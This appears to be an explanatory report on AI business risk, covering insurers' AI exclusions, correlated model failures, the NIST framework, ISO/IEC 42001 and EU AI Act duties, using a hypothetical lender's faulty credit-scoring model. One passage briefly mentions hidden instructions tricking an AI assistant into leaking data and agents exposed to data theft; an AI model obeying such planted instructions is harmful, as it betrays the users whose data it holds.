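The absolute exclusion applies to all AI, so there is no need to argue about what counts as generative. According to CSIS, W.R. Berkley's version excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation that AI was involved is enough to trigger it. If Zillow's policy had contained this exclusion, the insurer could have refused to contribute to the shareholder settlement, because the suit was about a pricing algorithm.

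This gives claimants' lawyers a reason to mention AI as little as possible. An insured defendant is more likely to pay, so lawyers will prefer to describe a failure as ordinary carelessness if they can. The insurer may then try to prove that its customer used AI.

### How far insurers have withdrawn

State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses from business policies, according to an April 2026 report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including large ones such as Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

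These numbers reflect what insurers are allowed to do, which many have not yet done. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS forecasts that exclusions will become normal at the next round of renewals. It also describes a change in which a policy still covers AI losses, but only up to a small part of its overall limit. A company that reads only the front page of its policy could miss this.

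Insurers that specialise in AI offer some cover, but with maximum limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for most claims against a regional employer, but even $50 million would have paid for only about 3% of Anthropic's settlement.

CSIS also reproduces a table, based on work by the insurance broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of business policy. It shows cover as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. Most of those 90 would be excluded even if AI weren't involved. Employment practices insurance, for example, doesn't cover patent infringement. Counting exclusions is therefore less useful than checking whether each kind of loss has at least one policy that covers it.

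Leung and colleagues come closer to answering this. They compared 55 AI threats, from invented answers to hijacked agents, with 26 insurance items: 14 AI policies or add-ons, six older types of policy and six exclusions. For each combination, three people independently coded whether the item expressly covered the threat, left coverage unclear, excluded the threat or did not address it. Language models helped find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions. If the coders still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

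Insurers are sorting AI risks by type, and the market is not simply growing or shrinking. Munich Re emphasises models that lose accuracy, Armilla emphasises invented answers and general AI liability, and Coalition responds to deepfakes. It is unclear whether older policies cover some other threats. For instance, hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into revealing data may or may not count as "unauthorised access" under a cyber policy.

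Three threats seem to fall outside ordinary insurance. The first is an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send messages out, which makes it easy for an attacker to steal the data. The paper recommends fixing the agent's design before trying to insure it. The second is AI washing, because insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate wrongdoing. The third is the failure of a single model that many insured companies use, and it is the only one Leung and colleagues consider truly new.

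The study relied on public material, a serious weakness that it discloses. If an insurer's product page said it covered invented answers, the study coded that threat as covered, but the contract may contain conditions that the page doesn't mention. The study therefore treats its count of covered threats as an upper limit. Some of the 55 threats also overlap, and the wording of several exclusions isn't public.

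CSIS's account of a retreat is compatible with the finding that insurers are sorting risks. Leung and colleagues count products, so a product with a few dozen customers counts as much as standard wording used across a market. The number of AI policies could grow while the average business loses cover.

### What insurance leaves the lender to pay

A company with good insurance may still have to pay its own fines. Many countries don't allow insurance against fines, on the principle that a penalty should hurt the offender. The UK's financial regulator, for example, forbids firms to insure against the fines it imposes. In the US, the rules vary by state. Policies may cover the legal costs of an investigation even where they can't cover any resulting fine.

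Suppose the invented lender settles the pensioners' claims for €3 million. It also spends €300,000 on lawyers and €200,000 on repairs, and pays a €1 million fine, for a total of €4.5 million. The company that changed the format of the income data accepts some responsibility, but its contract limits its liability to €80,000. The lender's professional liability policy covers claims and legal costs above the first €250,000:

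| | Policy without an AI limit | Policy with a €500,000 limit for AI losses | Policy with an absolute AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier pays | €80,000 | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Insurer pays | €3.05 million | €500,000 | Nothing |
| Lender pays | €1.37 million | €3.92 million | €4.42 million |

The same failure costs the lender about three times as much under the second or third policy as under the first. A change in the policy's wording at renewal could therefore affect the lender's finances more than many improvements to the model. The lender should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers automated credit decisions. It should also describe its use of AI accurately, because a false answer could give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim.

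Insurance also does not cover the business the lender lost while its scoring system was off, unless the lender bought separate interruption cover. Even then, the lender would have to show that the policy applies to a system it chose to switch off.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The criteria include whether losses occur at random, whether the insurer can estimate their size and frequency, whether it can bear the largest possible loss, and whether customers can afford the premium. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI in October 2025.

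CSIS describes the results inconsistently. In its most detailed account, AI fails three criteria, struggles with five and passes one, but elsewhere CSIS says that all six criteria that AI doesn't fail are at risk. In both versions, AI fails on the largest possible loss and on information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. The third failure is the average size of a loss in one passage and the frequency of losses in another. The difference matters little in practice, since insurers lack good data on both.

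To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes both to AI confidently producing false content, but Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books. CSIS also lists $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters using a deepfake, and $110 million that has only been claimed from Google. These are different risks that an insurer would price separately. Cover for chatbots that misquote fares might be quite easy to price once a few hundred airlines and shops had reported their claims.

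Information asymmetry is harder to solve. An insurer can't easily tell whether a bank checks its model for drift each month or merely has a document saying so, whereas it can send an engineer to see whether a warehouse has sprinklers. Companies with the most dangerous systems have the strongest reason to buy cover, which pushes up the price and drives away careful companies. Once insured, a company may also take less care. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, quoted by CSIS, the organisers said the responses were based mostly on opinion because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

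Insurers find the largest possible loss difficult to estimate because many companies rent the same few models, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million to an AI failure in a given year. It should expect to pay €10 million a year. If the failures are independent, €20 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years.

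Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone. The average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. Its €20 million would cover 2% of that. Signing up more customers makes an insurer safer in the first case, but here it only increases the possible loss.

Real failures will fall between these extremes. A model that starts giving bad medical advice may do no harm to a bank, and some firms will catch the errors before acting on them. Even if the failure affected only a tenth of the firms, though, the insurer would owe €100 million, five times what it had available. Insurers normally cover large losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but this helps less when the reinsurer's other clients have also insured users of the same model.

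Governments have helped insure comparable risks. The US limited and shared the liability of nuclear plant operators in 1957, the UK helped create a pool for terrorism insurance in 1993 after bombings in London, and the US agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses in 2002. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for catastrophic AI losses. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for AI companies to be required to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators are.

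The nuclear comparison has limits. CSIS notes that the US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of companies use AI models for different purposes. A government scheme could limit an insurer's largest loss, but the insurer would still know little about how each customer used AI, and taxpayers would share the cost of its resulting mistakes.

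### Whether insurers will make AI safer

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI in US business, because many companies treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. This seems exaggerated. Companies already accept risks they can't insure, including many fines, and most adopted AI without checking what their insurance policies said about it. But losing cover could deter a hospital, or a small supplier whose customers insist on proof of insurance, from using AI.

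The think tank would like insurers to set conditions instead of refusing cover, and there are good precedents. Fire insurers founded the US association that still writes fire safety codes, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. An insurer might similarly charge a lender less for comparing its refusal rates by age every month. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI, so there is some money for such a bargain.

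Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurance will reduce AI risk. They point to cyber insurance, which has mostly disappointed the many people who expected it to make companies more secure. An insurer can't reward good precautions if it doesn't know which ones prevent losses. It may also lose customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

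CSIS's own history of the cyber market partly supports them. One passage credits cyber insurers with setting the security standards that companies followed in practice. Another says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check customers' claims about their security, so insurers priced the risk without really controlling it. If the second account is right, AI insurers could easily end up in the same position, with a technology that changes faster.

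CSIS proposes building the missing checks first. It wants a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can learn what goes wrong and how much it costs. It also wants licensed independent organisations to verify how companies manage their systems. The proposal addresses the doubts about data fairly well, if companies report their failures honestly. It does less to solve the problem of competition, since an insurer could still attract customers by skipping the verification.

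Some insurers already inspect what they cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Testing one tool for one purpose is much easier than judging everything a large company does with a general-purpose model, so insurers will probably influence narrow systems first.

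Even a well-informed insurer has reason to prevent only the losses it might have to pay for. It gains nothing by preventing unfair rejections that applicants never discover.

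## What voluntary risk management frameworks cover

Risk management frameworks also cover harm that never leads to a claim, but organisations can choose whether to follow them. A framework is a structured list of what an organisation should do to find, assess and reduce its risks. For AI, the best known are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

Following a framework is legally voluntary, but a company may have little choice in practice. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that US agencies increasingly treat NIST's framework as a baseline, including when they buy software. Customers can require an ISO certificate by contract, and some US state laws have made following a framework part of a legal defence.

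### The NIST framework, applied to the lender

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It groups 72 outcomes, each describing something an organisation should have in place, under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* lists them all and stresses that they are not a checklist. An organisation can choose the outcomes that suit it, though NIST expects most to begin with govern and then map.

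The Govern function covers policies, responsibilities and legal duties. For the hypothetical lender, one output would be a page naming the scoring model's owner, the person authorized to switch it off, and the laws in the EU and Colorado that apply to the lender's refusals. With that page, the complaints handler who spotted the problem would have known whom to call.

In the map function, the organisation describes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, including with other companies' data and software. The lender would record that its income-data supplier might change the data format, and that applicants could then lose loans they deserve. After this work, the organisation should know enough to decide whether to use AI at all. EPIC, a US privacy group, points out that NIST recommends a solution without AI where that would be more trustworthy. For small loans, a simple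 rule about income and debts might do nearly as well as the lender's model.

Measure means testing the system before launch and regularly afterwards. The lender would benefit most from a monthly report that compares refusal rates by age and counts applications with no income. NIST also wants organisations to record the risks they can't measure, which for the lender include refusing people who would have repaid. Measure also includes a way for people to report problems and appeal, which would have given the retired teacher somewhere to send her pension statement.

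In Manage, the organisation decides what to do with the results. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it or accept it. It also needs a way to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. The lender would write a plan that states which warning stops automatic refusals, who makes the decision, and how staff will process applications in the meantime. Staff can't process every application by hand, so the plan would also have to state which applicants come first.

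### What NIST leaves to the organisation

None of the 72 outcomes has a pass mark. One outcome is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, which a yearly test would satisfy as well as a monthly one. The lender's fault lasted five months, so a yearly test could have missed it.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear (its risk tolerance). NIST advises organisations to follow existing law and to safely stop using a system if its risks are unacceptable, for example because it is already causing severe harm. But where no law or industry rule sets a limit, the lender decides what counts as unacceptable, so it could document a few hundred wrongful refusals a month and accept them.

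Banerjee and Raju make a related criticism in *CENTRY* (2026), arguing that the NIST and ISO frameworks organise risk management but do not estimate risk from how a system behaves. They propose a statistical model that would do this continuously, so they have an interest in stressing the gap. Still, the criticism fits the lender's case, because the lender could follow the framework conscientiously and still depend on an engineer thinking to count zero incomes.

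It is also unclear how much the framework helps. NIST left evaluating its effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether it had improved their risk management.

### The revision and the new profiles

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the online *Executive Summary*. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published the new version. NIST says it will update the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions for each outcome, only after it updates the framework.

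NIST is most likely to remove or change the outcomes on workforce diversity and the environmental impact of AI models. The instruction doesn't mention bias testing. Even if NIST weakened the outcomes on bias testing, the lender would need to keep testing, because discrimination law would still apply to its refusals.

NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or a sector. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, as Dhiman notes. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The note only outlines the planned profile, so power companies can't apply it yet.

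The US Department of the Treasury describes the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework as an adaptation of NIST's framework to the financial sector's operations, regulation and consumer protection. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a firm first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework's 230 control objectives are sorted by stage of adoption, so the firm can scale its controls to match. A lender with one scoring model would have less to do than a bank with hundreds.

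The law firm Lowenstein says that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop these objectives, and that many of the objectives call for a named owner and evidence that would satisfy an auditor. That makes them considerably more specific than NIST's outcomes. They may be especially useful to US banks because SR 26-2, the regulators' guidance on model risk, leaves out generative AI.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the standards behind it

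ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, processes and records through which an organisation governs its AI. The standard follows a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. For example, a lender might plan a monthly comparison of loan refusals by applicant age and start running it. If an internal check then found that nobody ran the August comparison because the analyst was on holiday, the lender would act by training a second analyst.

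An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organisation records which controls it applies in a Statement of Applicability. It must also assess its own risks and, where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, the impact on them. For the lender, this would mean recording both its own potential losses and those of refused applicants.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a standard for managing risks of any kind, to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Its basic process is to set the context, identify and analyse the risks, decide which ones need treatment, treat them, and keep monitoring. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance and no requirements, so an organisation can't be certified against it. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still use ISO/IEC 23894 as its method for the required risk assessment.

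### What a certificate shows

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation has to pass an audit by an independent certification body. The certificate is typically valid for three years, with a shorter audit each year.

A certificate shows that the organisation runs a management system that meets the standard, but not that any particular AI system is safe, accurate or fair. An auditor would check that the lender has a procedure for testing its models, that staff follow it, and that managers act on the results, but would not rescore 2,000 applicants to see whether the model had refused them correctly. If the procedure called for one test a year, the lender could have kept its certificate throughout the five months of wrongful refusals.

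A certificate is still useful to a customer or an insurer who can't look inside the company, because an auditor who asks for the past year's test results can often tell whether the company ran the tests. The buyer should also check the certificate's scope, since a vendor might have certified the department that makes its chatbot but not the one that makes its CV-screening tool.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act either. Dhiman calls treating it as proof "a category error with liability consequences". The Act regulates particular systems and the companies that provide or use them, while the standard concerns how an organisation runs itself, so a well-run organisation can still sell a system that breaks the law.

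### How the frameworks treat the three dimensions

| | Legal | Operational | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Asks organisations to understand and document the law, without listing duties | Covers testing, monitoring, recovery and switching off, without pass marks | Asks them to examine and document possible costs, but not to state amounts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation identifies its own obligations | 38 controls, regular audits and correction of faults | The organisation chooses how to assess its risks |
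| ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000 | The law is part of the context to consider | A general process for finding and treating risks | Analysis may use words, scores or money |

NIST's framework covers the financial dimension least. Thirteen of its 72 outcomes concern evaluating AI systems, but only one directly concerns the cost of their errors. That outcome covers "potential costs, including non-monetary costs", and the lender could meet it by writing "compensation and lost business: high". No outcome mentions reserves or insurance policies, although transferring a risk is one of the options under the "manage" function. The ISO standards seem to have a similar gap, since a company can rate its risks from one to five without estimating what they would cost in money.

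NIST's framework also covers the legal dimension briefly. Only about four of its outcomes refer directly to laws, legal risks or other people's rights, and one of those covers every legal requirement in a single sentence. This matters less than the thin financial coverage, because the lender can look up the law and ask a lawyer what it requires, but it has to choose its own method of estimating losses, such as FAIR.

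Not putting money first makes sense because the framework also covers harm to people, and an organisation's own losses can be a poor guide to that harm. But a board also has to decide whether to spend €200,000 on better monitoring, and a risk rating of "high" doesn't help much with that decision.

NIST goes further in its general guidance on technology risk. In October 2026 it published a draft on managing technology risks, including AI risks, across an enterprise. The aim, according to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), is to state risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. Witte (2026) explains in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* that departments' risk registers would feed into a single enterprise profile. The lender could use this draft alongside the AI framework,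 but it would have to connect the two itself. The comment period runs until 7 December 2026, so the details may change.

### One set of controls for several frameworks

A company that wants an ISO certificate, uses NIST's framework and must comply with the EU AI Act could easily test the same model three times. Dhiman describes how security, risk and legal teams each handle one of these and build separate inventories, registers and monitoring reports. With a single set of controls, a lender, for example, could test its loan refusals by age once and use the result for all three. It would also be harder for each team to assume that another had done the test.

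Companies use crosswalks, tables that match the items in one framework with those in another. The matches are often only partial. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) marks whether an item in NIST's framework falls wholly within one of its own controls or only overlaps with it. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) matches 47 of the 72 outcomes directly to another set of controls and the other 25 partially. That crosswalk is one person's work, drafted with AI assistance, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that about a third of the matches are incomplete. A company that reads a partial match as a full one will wrongly think its work is finished.

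Dhiman's paper, from August 2026, tries to combine ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act without hiding such differences. Dhiman extracted the principles, roles, controls and evidence requirements from the official texts, compared them, and sorted them into eight areas:

- accountability
- risk and impact assessment
- data
- transparency and records
- human oversight
- accuracy and security
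- monitoring after launch
- suppliers and general-purpose models

Each control links to every text it comes from, so a company can see what it has to change when one of those texts is amended.

All three texts treat risk management as continuous work throughout a system's life and call for documentation, human oversight, clear accountability and attention to suppliers.

The main objection to crosswalks, tables that match the provisions of one framework to those of another, is that they can make documents with different purposes look interchangeable. The EU AI Act is binding law about particular systems, NIST's framework is advice on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations. For instance, a company-wide policy on data quality may satisfy an ISO auditor, but it doesn't show that the data behind a lender's scoring model meets the Act's requirements.

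Voluntary frameworks and the AI Act also judge risk differently. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk because it is on a list. Even if a lender's own tests show that little risk remains, the lender still has every duty that comes with the classification. Conversely, a model that prices car insurance isn't on the Act's list, but it could overcharge thousands of drivers. Dhiman proposes recording each verdict separately and never averaging them, so that a good test result can't cancel a legal duty. This seems right and takes almost no effort.

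Whether the combined system saves work is unknown. Dhiman illustrated it with two hypothetical examples, a credit-scoring system and a tool that helps radiologists prioritise scans, but did not test it on real organisations. Dhiman suggests testing it by comparing the number of duplicated controls and detected gaps with those at a company that runs separate programmes. Dhiman assumes a large company that relies on cloud services and automation. A small lender with one model might spend more time maintaining the links between frameworks than it would save by avoiding duplicate tests.

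None of the eight areas is about money, so a lender that built all its controls from this taxonomy would still have to work out how large a loss could be, how much to set aside and what its insurance covers.

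## What the EU AI Act requires, sorted by dimension

The EU AI Act requires certain systems to meet much of what the voluntary frameworks recommend. Its operational duties resemble NIST's outcomes, and it adds legal duties towards regulators and the people a system affects. Its financial provisions are almost entirely fines.

### Which systems the Act covers

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), describes four classes of AI use. A single lender could have systems in all of them:

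| Class | Example at a lender | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Treating applicants badly because of social behaviour unrelated to credit | A ban |
| High risk | Scoring individual loan applicants | Duties on risk management, testing, records and oversight |
| Limited risk | A customer service chatbot | Customers must know they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No duties specific to the system |

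An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes hiring, education, law enforcement and credit scoring of individuals. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that it excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The invented lender's fraud checks would therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, even if they used the same faulty income data as its scoring model.

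A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents. The provider must record its reasons and register the system. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the lender can't use it for its scoring model.

### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk duties should have started in August 2026. A few days before the deadline, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The timetable is now:

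| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and machine-readable marking of content from older generative systems |
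| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (delayed by 16 months) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems built into products (delayed by 12 months) |

The lender's chatbot therefore already has to comply, but its scoring model does not. The duty to train staff has also become weaker. Companies must "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

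The lender may not have to do anything even in December 2027, because the Act covers a high-risk system already in service on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Parliament and Council, this exemption covers a whole "type and model", so a vendor that has sold one copy of a hiring tool by then can keep selling the unchanged version. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

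The Act doesn't define a significant change in design. Presumably replacing the model counts and correcting a typo in the code doesn't, while changing the lender's model to read a new pension field falls in between. A company could be tempted to leave a mediocre old model alone because improving it would make all the new duties apply.

Suppose the lender replaces its model in 2028 and the same fault with the pension field occurs. The lender would be both provider and deployer, so it would have the duties of both roles.

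### Article 9: which risks count

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, add any discovered once the system is in use, and take measures against them. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

*Article 9*, as published online by the European Commission, covers risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". For the lender, the relevant rights are mainly non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. The case of the 2,000 pensioners is therefore relevant because the model put older people at a disadvantage and used wrong information about them.

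The protected interests don't include the lender's own losses, such as lost interest, repair costs or a falling share price, however large. If the model had instead approved 2,000 borrowers who never repaid, the lender might have lost far more money, but Article 9 would hardly have applied to that loss.

Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for its users. Rising unemployment may stop many applicants from getting loans, but the lender can't fix that by redesigning its model.

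### Article 9: how far the provider must reduce them

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information and, if necessary, the training they need.

For the lender, a suitable design measure would be to have the software send any application with a recorded income of zero to a loan officer instead of refusing it. This is feasible because it takes only a few lines of code. A monthly comparison of refusals by age would count as a control, and a warning in the instructions about changes to the income data would count as information.

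"Technically feasible" is a demanding standard if taken literally, because it doesn't mention cost. The Commission's original proposal was stricter and required reducing risk "as far as possible". Teichmann reads the final text more leniently, in line with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. Under ALARP, a company can stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

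That reading is sensible, but it doesn't match Article 9's wording on design. Its best support is a separate paragraph that calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Until a court decides, a provider that rejects a feasible safeguard because of its price takes a legal risk, so the Act can conflict with an ordinary cost calculation.

The risk that remains after these measures must also be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no numerical limit. Teichmann observes that the Act doesn't settle how much bias is acceptable and leaves regulators and standards bodies to work out the levels over time. Until they do, the provider first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree.

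The two tests apply separately. Suppose the lender's new model wrongly refuses 3% of creditworthy applicants under 65 and 5% of those over 65, and it is technically feasible to reduce the second figure to 3.5%. The lender must do so even if it considers 5% acceptable. It must then decide whether 3.5% is acceptable, and keep the model out of use if it isn't. The lender's risk appetite doesn't settle this, because risk appetite covers losses the lender is willing to bear itself, and the applicants bear the losses from wrong refusals.

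Article 9 is stricter than NIST's framework about testing. The provider must test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The lender can choose its own thresholds, but must set them before testing. For example, it might decide that wrongful refusal rates for different age groups may differ by at most one percentage point.

### The other operational duties

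Five more articles cover how a high-risk system has to work:

| Article | What it requires | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Suitable training and test data, examined for bias | Include enough pensioners in the training data |
| 12, logs | Automatic records of relevant events | Record each score and the income figure behind it |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Let loan officers overturn refusals, and name someone who can switch the model off |
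| 15, performance | An "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Make the software raise an alarm when a data field is missing or changes |
| 72, monitoring | Collection and analysis of performance data after launch | Compare refusals by age every month |

Article 10 wouldn't have prevented the lender's failure. It governs the data a provider uses to build and test a model, which may have been good. The fault was in the data the model received later, which falls under Article 26. That article requires deployers to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative", as far as they control it. The lender chose the data supplier and built the connection, so it would struggle to argue that it had no control.

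The Omnibus lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if doing so is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and they follow a list of safeguards. Age isn't one of the GDPR's sensitive categories, so the lender doesn't need this permission to compare refusals by age.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* also includes the requirement that systems "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. That covers drift, at least in principle. But like Article 9 it contains no figures, so the lender would have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate for a credit score.

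Human oversight has to suit the system's risks and how independently it operates, so a person doesn't necessarily have to check every decision. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", so a junior employee who approves 300 refusals an hour would not be enough. The GDPR separately restricts important decisions that software makes alone, which could make the lender's automatic refusals unlawful even if its oversight satisfied the AI Act.

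If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. After its engineers found the unread field, the lender could not legally have kept the model running for another three months while waiting for a new budget.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is quite short. The lender discovered its fault after about five months, so it could have lawfully deleted the records of the first refusals about a month later, before most applicants had complained. It would do better to keep its logs until the time limits for claims have passed.

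### Legal duties before launch

Before selling or using its system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

The lender would therefore examine its own model and documents, sign a declaration that the model complies, attach the CE marking (the EU's sign of conformity) and register the model in an EU database. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces these duties. Any later substantial modification would require a new assessment. Nobody outside the company has to examine the model before the lender uses it on applicants, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on whether the lender expects an inspection.

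As a deployer, the lender must also assess the model's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private companies don't have this duty. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score individuals' credit or use AI to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain:

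- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what could harm them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the authority and updates them when something changes. If the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires already covers a point, the deployer can refer to that assessment or copy the relevant part.

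This assessment is closest to the second entry in a risk register, which covers what affected people could lose. Like any risk scenario, it has to be specific to be useful. A scenario such as "Applicants whose income is mostly a pension may appear to have no income if the supplier changes its data" might have led somebody to check.

### Explanations and incident reports

A lender that uses a high-risk system to decide on loans must tell applicants so. An applicant who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The quotation is from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

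For the retired teacher, a good explanation would be that the model recorded her income as zero. She could correct that in one email, and the lender would learn about the fault in the first month. The explanation "Your score was below our threshold" would be true but wouldn't help either of them.

It isn't clear whether people already have this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, because Article 86 is not in the three sections of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right doesn't yet apply to any decision.

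Providers must report serious incidents to the authority, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. The definition covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act).

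The lender's failure could fall under the last of these. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination in granting credit on grounds that include age. It allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them, but an unread data field hardly does. The lender also used inaccurate personal data about 2,000 people, and the GDPR protects a fundamental right. The lender should probably report the failure. A purely financial loss, such as Zillow's, would not be a serious incident under this definition.

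### Fines, and what the Act leaves out about money

The maximum fine depends on the type of breach, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101*:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other breaches | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

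For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these "small mid-caps" have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

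The size limits can greatly affect the maximum fine. If the lender has 700 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine for most breaches is 3% of turnover, or €3 million. If it hires another 60 people and loses its small mid-cap status, the maximum rises to €15 million.

These are the maximum fines, and an actual fine may be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what the company did to limit the harm. A monthly check that caught the fault after 400 refusals could therefore reduce the fine as well as the number of claims.

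The middle penalty tier covers deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, so the penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law. A lender operating in several countries would have to check each country's law.

Some companies can face further costs. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also supervises certain systems, including those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If it finds a breach, it can charge the company for the investigation. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys an order. For a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, the maximum is €500,000 a day.

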